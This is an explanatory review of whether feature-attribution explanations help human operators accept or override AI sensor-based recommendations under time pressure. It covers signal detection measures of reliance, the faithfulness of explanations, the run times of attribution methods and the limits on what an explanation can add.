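# Whether post-hoc explanations help operators override AI recommendations based on sensor data under time pressure

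## The operator's choice and how a good override is measured

Many AI systems that read sensors recommend an action, which a human operator accepts or rejects. These systems classify aircraft on radar, flag deteriorating patients from bedside monitors and warn of faults in machinery. Their models are usually too complex for anyone to interpret directly, so designers often add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an output that a separate procedure produces after the model has made it. One common kind, feature attribution, scores each input (a pixel, a reading, a whole sensor) for its part in the output. A saliency map shows those scores as a heatmap over an image or a signal. Designers hope that operators who can see what a recommendation was based on will reject the bad ones and accept the good ones. Whether this works is disputed, and the evidence is most limited for operators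 who have only seconds to decide.

In counter-drone defence at an airport, for example, software merges readings from radar, radio monitoring and cameras into one track on a map, a step engineers call sensor fusion. Suppose a track appears two kilometres out with the label "hostile". The operator can accept the label and start the response, or override it, which means rejecting the recommendation and acting otherwise. The radar return could come from a drone with a payload or from a large gull. The camera shows a few grey pixels against cloud. Next to the label are a long bar for radar and a short bar for the camera, and a heatmap covers the middle of the camera image.

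The scene is an illustration, but *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) describes the same working conditions, based on trials of several vendors' equipment. Operators have to tell drones from birds and resolve contradictions between sensors, often within seconds. In the worst cases, such as a drone carrying explosives, they may have a few tens of seconds for everything from detection to response. The display features the study favours include small bars showing each sensor's contribution. It also reports that operators calibrated their trust better and "second-guessed less" when a system that reclassified a track briefly showed which sensors or features had driven the change.

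The short rationale helped operators if the labels they stopped doubting were right, but did harm if those labels were wrong. Doroftei and colleagues used real sensors and working operators, which most research in this area lacks, but they don't publish how many right and wrong labels the operators accepted and overrode, so readers can't tell which happened.

### Four outcomes

The missing counts would fill the four cells on which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) base their analysis of AI-assisted decisions in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

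| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| Operator overrides | Underreliance (a needless override) | Correct override |

Overreliance means accepting recommendations that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting recommendations that are right. Some authors use the words more loosely. Schoeffer and colleagues also speak of over-reliance when a person accepts a larger share of recommendations than the share that is right. This compares only totals, so it doesn't show which cases went wrong.

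Most studies in this literature simplify the choice to two labels, so overriding a wrong label always yields the right one. A real display may offer more, such as drone, bird, aircraft and unknown, so an operator can reject a wrong label and choose another wrong one.

### A hundred tracks

Suppose a system labels 100 tracks as hostile or harmless and gets 90 right. An operator who sees the labels without explanations overrides 6 of the 10 wrong labels and 9 of the 90 right ones. The operator has corrected most of the system's errors, but the total is now 6 + 81 = 87 correct decisions, three fewer than the system would have made alone.

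With an explanation that helps, the operator overrides 8 of the wrong labels and only 5 of the right ones, so 93 decisions end up correct. If the explanation instead only makes the system look competent, the operator overrides 2 wrong labels and 1 right one, and 91 decisions end up correct. That is more than the 87 without an explanation and the 90 the system gets right alone, but the operator accepts 8 wrong labels, compared with 4 without an explanation.

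Psychologists separate these effects using signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI, with an inaccurate or unfair output as the signal. In the drone example, the signal is a wrong label, a correct override is a hit, and a needless override is a false alarm. The theory assumes that every label arouses some suspicion in the operator. Wrong labels arouse more on average, but some correct labels arouse more than some wrong ones. The operator overrides whenever suspicion passes a threshold called the response criterion.

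Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong labels arouse and the average that right ones arouse, in units of standard deviation. It measures how well the operator tells wrong from right. The criterion, c, measures how readily the operator overrides at all. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas as

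d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the bare label, H is 6/10 and F is 9/90, so d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table. Its last two rows rest on an extra assumption, which comes up below.

| | Bare label | Helpful explanation | Merely persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
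| Wrong labels overridden (of 10) | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Right labels overridden (of 90) | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 87 | 93 | 91 |
| Labels accepted (of 100) | 85 | 87 | 97 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Criterion, c | 0.51 | 0.38 | 1.56 |
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| RSR | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The helpful explanation raised sensitivity by almost one standard deviation and moved the criterion only slightly. The persuasive one left sensitivity about the same but raised the criterion by one unit, so the operator became no better at spotting errors and much less willing to object. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard this separation of sensitivity from bias as the theory's main contribution to psychology. They give the example of radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some were more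 willing than others to report disease.

With only ten wrong labels, one more catch shifts d′ noticeably. When an operator catches all the errors or none, z becomes infinite, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the usual correction of adding half a case to each count. Here that gives sensitivities of 1.5, 2.3 and 1.4. The formulas also assume that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong labels. Testing that assumption takes graded confidence ratings, as Stanislaw and Todorov note, so accept-or-override data are not enough. The difference between 1.5 and 1.4 is therefore too small to interpret.

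Authors also define the signal differently. Benk and Miller count a hit when a participant finds what the task asks for, whatever the AI recommended. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats accepting the advice as the "yes" response, so a negative c describes a person who readily accepts advice, whereas in the table above it would describe a person who readily overrides it.

### Why accuracy, agreement and trust are not enough

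Accuracy is the measure researchers reach for most. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 16 of them reported the accuracy of final decisions. The trouble is that when a system is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its output will tend to raise accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues work this out for a person with no ability at all to tell good recommendations from bad. If the system is right with probability p and the person accepts a share A of its recommendations at random, expected accuracy is

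(1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A.

When p is 0.9, each additional recommendation accepted out of 100 adds 0.8 correct decisions on average, even if the operator can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. By the same analysis, an operator who overrides more than 20 of the 100 will make fewer correct decisions than the system's 90, even after catching every error.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that, in general, teams of people and AI can achieve the same gain in accuracy by taking more correct advice or by telling correct advice from incorrect. An experiment that reports only that explanations raised accuracy from 87 to 91 therefore hasn't shown that they helped anyone catch a mistake.

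Whether 91 is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Accuracy treats accepting a wrong label and overriding a right one as equally bad. Suppose accepting a wrong label does twice as much harm as a needless override. The bare label and the persuasive explanation then each lead to 17 units of harm, and the helpful explanation leads to 9. At any higher ratio, the persuasive explanation does more harm than the bare label, and a site guarding against explosives would presumably set the ratio well above two.

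The best threshold for overriding depends on how harmful a wrong override is compared with a missed error. If they are equally harmful and one label in ten is wrong, the ideal operator overrides only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to arise with a wrong label as with a right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly treats overreliance as a threshold for accepting AI output that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. It also warns test designers that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. If 10 of 100 labels were wrong, an operator who overrode all 100 would catch every error but also override 90 correct labels.

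Agreement rates are a worse measure than accuracy. In the example, the operator accepts 85 bare labels, 87 with the helpful explanation and 97 with the persuasive one, so the agreement rate rises most with the explanation that did not help. The share of overrides that are correct is no more reliable. It rises from 6 in 15 with the bare label to 8 in 13 with the helpful explanation and 2 in 3 with the persuasive one, because an operator who objects only three times can easily be right twice. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance at a given level of acceptance, but here it also rates the persuasive explanation above the bare label, at 0.67 against 0.60, with the helpful explanation at 0.80.

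Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of whether operators override well. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person can follow advice without trusting its source, or trust the source and reject the advice. In practice, the two are only loosely linked. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on an AI system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with it. As the table shows, people can agree with a system and still let most of its errors through.

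Schemmer and colleagues devised two measures of how well people choose between their own judgment and an AI's advice. Participants first decide alone, then see the advice and decide again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the first answer matched the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the advice or simply had the same opinion.

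Suppose the drone operator, judging alone, would have been right on 8 of the 10 tracks that the system got wrong and wrong on 18 of the 90 that it got right. With the bare label, the operator keeps the correct judgment on 6 of those 8 (RSR 0.75) and accepts the system's correction on 9 of those 18 (RAIR 0.50). The persuasive explanation produces the highest RAIR, 0.94, but lowers RSR to 0.25. Only the helpful explanation raises both. Ranking by RAIR alone would therefore wrongly favor the persuasive explanation, as would ranking by the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user moved to the system's side.

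The pair is hard to use under a deadline because it requires an initial judgment from the operator. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 collected one. But an operator with ten seconds sees the track and its label together and has no time to record an initial judgment, and asking for one would change the task. d′ and c fit most real control rooms better because they are calculated from hits and false alarms, which don't require an initial judgment.

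Laboratory error rates also affect how results apply to the field. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate but selected cases so that half of its advice was wrong. That yields plenty of errors to study, and at p = 0.5 blind acceptance brings no gain under the formula above, so a gain in accuracy means more than it would in the field. But someone who sees an error in half the cases has good reason to stay suspicious, which an operator who sees one error a week may lack.

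### Faithful and plausible explanations

These measures all concern the operator, but the explanation itself can also be assessed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. It will produce reasons that sound human but may not be the model's reasons.

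In the drone case, the camera model might have learned to associate a certain kind of cloud with hostile tracks because the hostile examples in its training data happened to come from overcast days. A heatmap highlighting the object's rotor arms would then look sensible but misrepresent what the model relied on. An accurate heatmap would highlight the cloud, which would look absurd but give the operator an excellent reason to doubt the label. It could also lead the operator to override needlessly, since the model may rely on the cloud and still be right.

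*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation's plausibility has nothing to do with whether the model is right. Plausibility also varies with the user's knowledge and biases. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) therefore concludes that user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness. Operators who report that a heatmap made sense to them are describing how it looked, and they cannot tell whether it matched the model.

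Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who mistakes an invented rationale for the real grounds of a risk score. For an operator, the danger is ending up in the right-hand column of the table. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can lead there, because its presence alone can reassure people.

### What counts as time pressure

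A person is under time pressure when the deadline is short enough to change how they decide. An air-defence operator may have seconds, while an intensive-care doctor weighing a recommended change of dose may have minutes, with several other patients waiting. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked participants to spot fake hotel reviews and paid a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Participants averaged about 30 seconds without the limit and about 20 with it, so they hurried well beyond what was needed to meet it.

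Ordinary laboratory decisions take longer than a drone alert allows. Benk and Miller's participants, who solved word puzzles with no deadline, took an average of 28.9 seconds when given only a recommendation and 48.5 seconds when given tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. An operator who must detect, classify, escalate and respond within a few tens of seconds cannot take that long over one judgment. Reading an explanation uses some of the available time, as does checking it against the camera. The verification cost of a recommendation is the time and effort needed to check it, with or without an explanation.

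Whether an explanation helps a hurried operator therefore depends on whether it is faithful and whether the operator can understand it within seconds and change the decision in the right direction. Researchers have to test these separately. They can test faithfulness on a computer without an operator, but they need people working under time pressure to test whether the explanation improves decisions. An unfaithful heatmap that is easy to read could move the operator from the bare-label column of the table to the persuasive one. A faithful heatmap that takes forty seconds to interpret would leave the operator with the bare label and less time to look at the camera.

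## How feature attributions are computed from sensor data

Software has to compute a heatmap before the operator can read it, which uses up some of the few seconds the operator has to decide. Some methods finish in hundredths of a second and others take minutes. They also measure different things, so two heatmaps can highlight different sensors as important even when the software has computed both correctly.

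Every method here starts with a trained model that turns an input x into a score F(x), such as the score for "hostile". The method then estimates how the score responds when parts of the input, called features, change, and divides credit for the score among the features.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient shows how fast the score would change if one feature changed by a tiny amount. The simplest saliency map plots its size at each pixel:

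saliencyᵢ = |∂F(x)/∂xᵢ|

The software runs the model forward once to get the score and backward once to get the gradients for all pixels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the resulting gradient maps tend to be noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, so it can miss how much the score depends on that input. For example, if a radar return is so strong that the score has levelled off near its maximum, weakening the return slightly barely changes the score. The radar's gradient is then close to zero, even if the score would fall sharply without the radar.

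Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), cover the whole distance to the actual input from a reference input x′, which represents "nothing there":

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, the software picks K points between x′ and x, averages the gradients at those points, and multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's change from x′ to x. This takes K forward and backward passes through the model, often about 50. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the actual score and the reference score.

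### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) shows which regions of an image raise the score. It suits networks with convolutional layers, whose filters each produce a feature map, a small grid showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears in each part of the image. The software takes the feature maps Aᵏ, usually from the last such layer, and computes the gradient of the score at each of their Z cells. It averages these gradients to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, the step written ReLU:

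wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  and  heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

The method takes one forward run and one backward run, and needs no reference input. The software then stretches the small grid to the size of the image. The benchmark in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used images of 224 × 224 pixels, and several models had a final grid of only 7 × 7, so each cell covered 32 × 32 pixels. A distant drone a few pixels wide would sit inside a single cell, and the stretching would produce the smooth blob around it on the screen.

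Setting negative values to zero also removes the evidence against the label. If a wing-like shape lowered the "hostile" score, a Grad-CAM map for "hostile" wouldn't show it.

### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how far the score falls:

occlusion(R) = F(x) − F(x with region R replaced)

The software usually slides a grey or zero-valued patch across the image and runs the model once at each position. With a 16-pixel patch on a 224 × 224 image, the model runs 196 times if the patch moves 16 pixels at a time and 43,681 times if it moves one pixel at a time. For time series, the patch is a window of time. *LiteInception* (2026), which diagnoses faults in light aircraft from their sensor records, lists sensitivity to window size as the method's limitation. A two-second window could easily miss a slow temperature drift, because the drift on either side remains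 in the model's input.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) covers many parts at once. Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, in *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, describe the steps for an image. The software divides it into super-pixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and brightness. It makes many copies in which a uniform colour replaces a random selection of super-pixels, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results:

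F ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

Here zⱼ is 1 if super-pixel j is visible and 0 if it is covered, and the coefficient bⱼ is the super-pixel's attribution. The fit normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. LIME runs the model once per copy, typically hundreds or thousands of times. Because the copies are random, repeating the procedure can give a somewhat different map.

Occlusion and LIME need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can be used even when a vendor keeps its model secret. Stramandinoli and colleagues at the defence company Raytheon expected vendors to do this with software that recognises aircraft in satellite images. Their prototype trains a second, open model to imitate the closed one, so that methods such as Grad-CAM can run on the copy. The resulting heatmap describes the copy, which may rely on different parts of the image to reach the same label.

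### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payoff is the score. Starting from the reference input, the software switches features to their actual values one at a time and records how much each one adds. A feature's Shapley value is its average addition over every possible order. With n features, and S standing for any set of features that doesn't include i,

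φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)].

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share the same additive form.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that calculating Shapley values exactly takes a model run for every subset of features, or 2ⁿ runs for n features. Three sensors need 8 runs and 20 sensors need more than a million. Images have too many features for this, so software approximates the values. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to a sample of subsets, much as LIME does, with weights that make the coefficients approach Shapley values. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of reference inputs. For models made of decision trees, which are common for tabular readings, TreeSHAP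 is much faster, and its running time depends on the number and size of the trees.

### Run times

Nishankar and colleagues timed 13 methods on eight image models using a single graphics processor. Times for some of the same methods also appear in *Extremal Contours* (2025), *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) and, for aerial and satellite scenes, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025). The table gives seconds per image.

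| | Gradient | Grad-CAM | GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients | LIME | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.48 | 1.5 | 11 |
| *Extremal Contours* | – | 0.020 (Grad-CAM++) | 0.032 | 0.099 | – | – |
| *Hidden Monotonicity* (ResNet18 model) | 0.006 | – | 0.008 | 0.007 | – | 238 |
| *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* | – | under 1 | – | – | 29 | 2.0 |

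Reported runtimes for occlusion range from two seconds to four minutes, presumably because patch size, step and hardware differed. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, SmoothGrad took 0.021 seconds, less than the single gradient calculation it is supposed to repeat many times. At that scale, software overhead probably matters more than the method, so small differences in runtime mean little.

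An operator with ten seconds to decide wouldn't notice the delay from a gradient or Grad-CAM, and could wait half a second for integrated gradients. LIME might take one second or all ten, and occlusion could easily take longer than that. These times are from computers with graphics processors, and a small computer aboard a drone would probably be slower.

When occlusion is too slow, designers can replace it with a faster method. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) tested this on a model that detects prostate cancer on microscope slides, using methods of the Grad-CAM family that need only one pass. An expert looked at maps for 87 slides and judged that two of these methods, CAM and HiResCAM, highlighted the cancer patterns that earlier work had found with occlusion. CAM also highlighted patterns of non-cancerous tissue. These findings rest on one person's visual judgment of the maps, and the study did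 not measure diagnoses.

The delay also depends on how many features the display shows. If it shows only three bars, one each for radar, radio and camera, exact Shapley values take eight model runs and occlusion takes four, counting the run on the unchanged input.

### Two sensors that agree

Suppose a counter-drone system sets its alarm score to the higher of two sensor scores:

f = max(radar, camera)

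The radar gives 0.9, the camera gives 0.8, and the reference input is 0 for both. The alarm score is therefore 0.9.

Occlusion replaces each sensor's reading with 0 in turn. Replacing the radar reading lowers the score from 0.9 to the camera's 0.8, so the radar's attribution is 0.1. Replacing the camera reading leaves the score at 0.9, so the camera's attribution is 0.

Shapley values average each sensor's contribution over the two orders in which the sensors can be added. If the radar comes first, it adds 0.9 and the camera adds nothing. If the camera comes first, it adds 0.8 and the radar adds the remaining 0.1. The radar's average is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 and the camera's is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4.

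Integrated gradients increases both sensor readings proportionally from 0 to their actual values. The radar reading stays higher throughout, so the score depends only on the radar, with a gradient of 1 for the radar and 0 for the camera. The attributions are therefore 0.9 for the radar and 0 for the camera.

An operator checking whether the camera supports the alarm would conclude from the Shapley bars that it does, almost as much as the radar. The camera has no bar in the other two displays. All three displays are computed correctly, but they differ because the sensors are redundant. Either sensor alone could produce a score of at least 0.8, and each method allocates that shared 0.8 differently. Occlusion assigns it to neither sensor, because the score stays at 0.8 or higher when either one is removed. Shapley values split it equally, and integrated gradients assign all of it to the radar.

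LIME's attributions depend on how it weights the four on-off combinations. Equal weights give (0.5, 0.4), the same as Shapley values. As combinations close to the actual input get more weight, the attributions move towards occlusion's (0.1, 0).

A few variations show what drives the disagreement. The radar reads 0.9 throughout.

| Fusion rule | Camera | Reference (radar, camera) | Occlusion | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
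|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 0.8 | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.9, 0) |
| Higher score | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| Average score | 0.8 | (0, 0) | (0.45, 0.4) | (0.45, 0.4) | (0.45, 0.4) |
| Lower score | 0.8 | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0.8) |
| Higher score | 0.8 | (0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) | (0.25, 0.15) | (0.15, 0.25) |

When the system averages the two sensors' scores, neither sensor can substitute for the other, and the attribution methods agree. The methods disagree again when the system uses the lower score, because a low score from either sensor can then block the alarm, so each sensor's effect depends on the other's score.

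The second row is troubling for an operator because integrated gradients give (0.9, 0) both when the camera detects nothing and when its score strongly supports the radar's. An operator looking at those bars can't tell a confirmed alarm from an unconfirmed one. In this system, displaying the two sensor scores, 0.9 and 0.8, would let the operator tell the difference without any attribution. That isn't possible when a network merges the raw signals and never computes a separate score for each sensor.

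### Choosing the reference input

The last row of the table changes only the reference. Suppose the camera software normally gives 0.5 for an empty but cloudy sky, and the designer uses that value to mean "nothing there". Integrated gradients now give the camera 0.25 and the radar 0.15, while Shapley values give the camera 0.15 and the radar 0.25. Occlusion doesn't change, because the radar's 0.9 still exceeds the 0.5 that replaces the camera's reading.

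*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests using a reference input for which the model's score is near zero, such as a black image for image models. A black reference is poorly suited to a dark drone against a bright sky, because integrated gradients scale each pixel's attribution by the difference between its actual value and its reference value. A black pixel on the drone's body therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model relied on it.

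Using zero as the reference causes similar problems with other sensors. In a model that predicts deterioration, a heart rate of zero would represent cardiac arrest rather than "no information". If engineers have rescaled the readings so that their average is zero, a zero reference represents an average patient. This is more sensible, but the attributions then explain how the prediction differs from the one for an average patient, not from a prediction made with no information. In a radar image in decibels, zero represents an echo of some agreed strength, so the background noise level would be a better reference.

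Replacing features separately can create inputs that never occur, such as a strong radar return from a large object 50 metres away combined with a camera image of clear sky. The model may score such inputs erratically, and occlusion, LIME and SHAP all use these scores.

### What the display hides

Most image displays lay a semi-transparent heatmap over the picture. The software usually first divides every value by the map's largest value, as *CHiQPM* (2025) describes, so the strongest region always gets the strongest colour. A map with a maximum attribution of 0.02 therefore looks as vivid as one with a maximum of 0.9. *CHiQPM* instead dims the colours when the underlying feature is only weakly active compared with its activity in the training data.

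Rescaling can also hide disagreements between methods. To compare maps fairly, Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled each map so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. A display that did this to the two-sensor example would show a full bar for the radar and an empty bar for the camera, whether it used occlusion, Shapley values or integrated gradients. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so evidence for the label and evidence against it look the same.

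Many displays show only attribution values above a cut-off, and no single cut-off suits every image. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) looked for the cut-off that made heatmaps of brain scans best match the tumour's outline. The best cut-off ranged from the 71st percentile to the 96th, so the display showed between 4% and 29% of the image. Finding these cut-offs required the tumour's true outline, which an operator doesn't have.

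A map's cut-off and drawing style affect what people conclude from it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object in a photograph. Each question showed nine versions of one map with different cut-offs, and participants picked all the versions that captured the object. As the overlap between map and object increased, people who saw heatmaps or contour lines accepted more versions than people who saw plain black-and-white masks. Participants also accepted more versions when maps spilled over the object's edges (3.6 on average) than when they covered only part of it (2.4). The participants had no deadline and judged only the match, but operators make much the same judgement when they check that a map highlights the drone. A coarse Grad-CAM map that covers a small drone and a lot of sky is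 the kind these participants tended to accept.

Colour seems to matter less than one might expect, because a better palette won't do much for people who barely understand what a heatmap means. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that rainbow scales, running from blue for unimportant to red for important, are still the norm for saliency maps despite controversy. The usual objection is that they make smooth changes look like sharp edges. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, tested three other colour scales on 455 people and found similar performance with each. Accuracy averaged 51%, while participants' confidence averaged 73%. One of the scales, Cividis, was meant to help people with colour vision deficiency, but it didn't close the gap in confidence between visually impaired participants and the rest, and sometimes made things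 worse.

For time series, the display is usually a coloured band behind the trace, with one row per sensor. The band shows when a reading mattered to the model, but not whether it was too high, too low or changing too fast. *LiteInception* notes that Grad-CAM's resolution depends on the feature maps here too. If a network condenses 32 readings into one cell and the sensor reports once a second, the map can locate a fault only to within about half a minute.

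Radar and sonar returns often reach the model as an image too, with distance on one axis and speed or frequency on the other. The screen already uses colour to show echo strength, so overlaying a coloured heatmap makes it harder to see the signal the operator needs to check. Smoothing makes the heatmap tidier, but it can spread a narrow line, such as the trace of a spinning rotor, into the surrounding noise.

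One bar per sensor on a fused track is quicker to read, but the software has to add up many attributions to draw each bar. Suppose that in the camera image the rotor arms contribute +0.4 to "hostile" and a wing-like outline contributes −0.3. The sum is 0.1, so the camera gets a short bar and seems irrelevant, although the image contains strong evidence for and against "hostile". Adding absolute values gives 0.7 and a long bar, which an operator could mistake for strong support. This method also tends to lengthen the camera's bar relative to the radar's, because thousands of pixels each contribute a little noise and the radar may supply only a handful of numbers.

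Stramandinoli and colleagues argue that explanations in terms of concepts operators already use serve them better than explanations in terms of pixels. For an aircraft, these concepts could be the number of engines or the shape of the wings. Either a person has to label examples of each concept or an algorithm has to find the concepts automatically. Both methods can leave out the concept the model relied on.

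### Two systems built for aerial images

Hogan and Aouf (2025), in *DetDSHAP*, adapted SHAP to object detectors for drones. A detector draws many candidate boxes on one image, so each explanation must be for a particular box. DetDSHAP runs the detector forward and stores its internal activations. It then keeps only the boxes that overlap the chosen one by at least 70% (shared area divided by combined area) and sets the rest to zero. Next, it passes credit for the output backward through the layers, using a fast approximation called DeepSHAP. At each nonlinear step, DeepSHAP multiplies the credit by Δy/Δx, the change in output over the change in input relative to a reference. When Δx is almost zero, the ratio becomes unstable, so DetDSHAP uses the ordinary derivative instead.

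Hogan and Aouf average over a set of reference images to avoid depending on a single one. Their maps also keep negative values. In their example of a car in snow, red traces the edges of the bonnet, grille and headlights, while blue marks bright patches of snow that misled the detector. Grad-CAM produced a broad blob over the bonnet and windscreen of the same car. An operator could in principle use the blue patches to see what counted against a detection.

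Hogan and Aouf tested DetDSHAP only on camera images. Their published times of 1.2 to 6.4 milliseconds are for running the detector before and after they shrank it, and don't include computing the explanation. They didn't test the maps with operators.

*Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues, 2026) describes Digital Shield, a system that detects 12 classes of object in aerial images, including tanks, aircraft and civilian vehicles, at 35 frames per second. To reduce computation, it produces a SHAP map only when the object belongs to a high-priority class such as weapons or tanks, the detector's confidence falls in an uncertain range such as 0.4 to 0.6, or the operator asks for one.

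The rules save computation, but they provide no map for some of the errors an operator most needs to catch. If the detector labels a disguised artillery piece a civilian vehicle with 95% confidence, no map appears unless the operator already has a reason to ask for one. The rate of 35 frames per second covers only detection. Al-Omari and colleagues call SHAP suitable for real-time use but give no run time for it. If it took 1.5 seconds, as LIME did in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, about 50 new frames would arrive before the map appeared.

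Al-Omari and colleagues expect the maps to help operators dismiss false alarms, such as a desert shadow detected as a truck. They haven't tested this, and they leave measuring the maps' effect on operators' accuracy, speed and confidence to future work.

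## What an explanation can add in principle

Al-Omari and colleagues' SHAP map of the desert shadow would come from the same image and model that produced the label "truck". The software uses no second photograph or other sensor, so the map contains no new measurement of the desert.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turned this observation into a theorem. They treat an explanation z as a function of the model's input x and its output ŷ, and ask how well an ideal decision-maker could do with and without it. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each combination of input, output and true state occurs, and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If R is that payoff, then

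R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ).

Anyone who has the model's inputs x and its recommendation ŷ could in principle work out the explanation z, so seeing z can't change the probability that the recommendation is right. The same reasoning implies that the recommendation also adds nothing if the decision-maker has all the model's inputs.

A classifier helps drone operators because people can't turn raw radar returns into probabilities in their heads, and an explanation might help for a similar reason. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe one imperfect decision-maker who extracts too little from the input, and another who has the right beliefs but chooses badly for lack of time or computing power. An explanation could help either of them. It couldn't help a person who knows nothing about how inputs, outputs and the truth are related, unless it directly gave something like the probability of an error.

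Operators also often lack part of x. If a fused track hides the raw radar return, for example, a radar bar conveys something about that return. Displaying the return itself would convey at least as much, but only to an operator with time to interpret it.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) identifies a similar limit on what people can learn from explanations. Once people can see a prediction, an explanation derived only from the model can't improve their understanding of the model's errors unless they have some knowledge of the task. In the paper's example, an alien sorts texts by topic. From a highlight on "basketball", the alien can learn what the model associates with sport, but not whether the text is about sport.

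An explanation can help by directing attention to something the operator would have missed, saving time, or exposing a reason that the operator knows to be bad. An operator who knows the task can notice that the model used something irrelevant, such as the cloud behind a drone, or used something relevant in the wrong direction, such as counting perfectly still hovering as evidence for "gull".

### When an odd heatmap justifies an override

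A heatmap that highlights the cloud is a reason to doubt the label, but how much depends on how often the maps look odd when the label is right. Suppose the system mislabels 10 of 100 tracks, and the map looks odd for 60% of the mislabeled tracks and 20% of the correctly labeled ones.

| | Map looks odd | Map looks normal | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Label right | 18 | 72 | 90 |
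| Chance of error | 25% | 5% | 10% |

An odd map raises the chance of error from 10% to 25%, so the label is still three times as likely to be right as wrong. An operator who overrode all 24 labels with odd maps would fix 6 errors and create 18, reducing correct decisions from 90 to 78.

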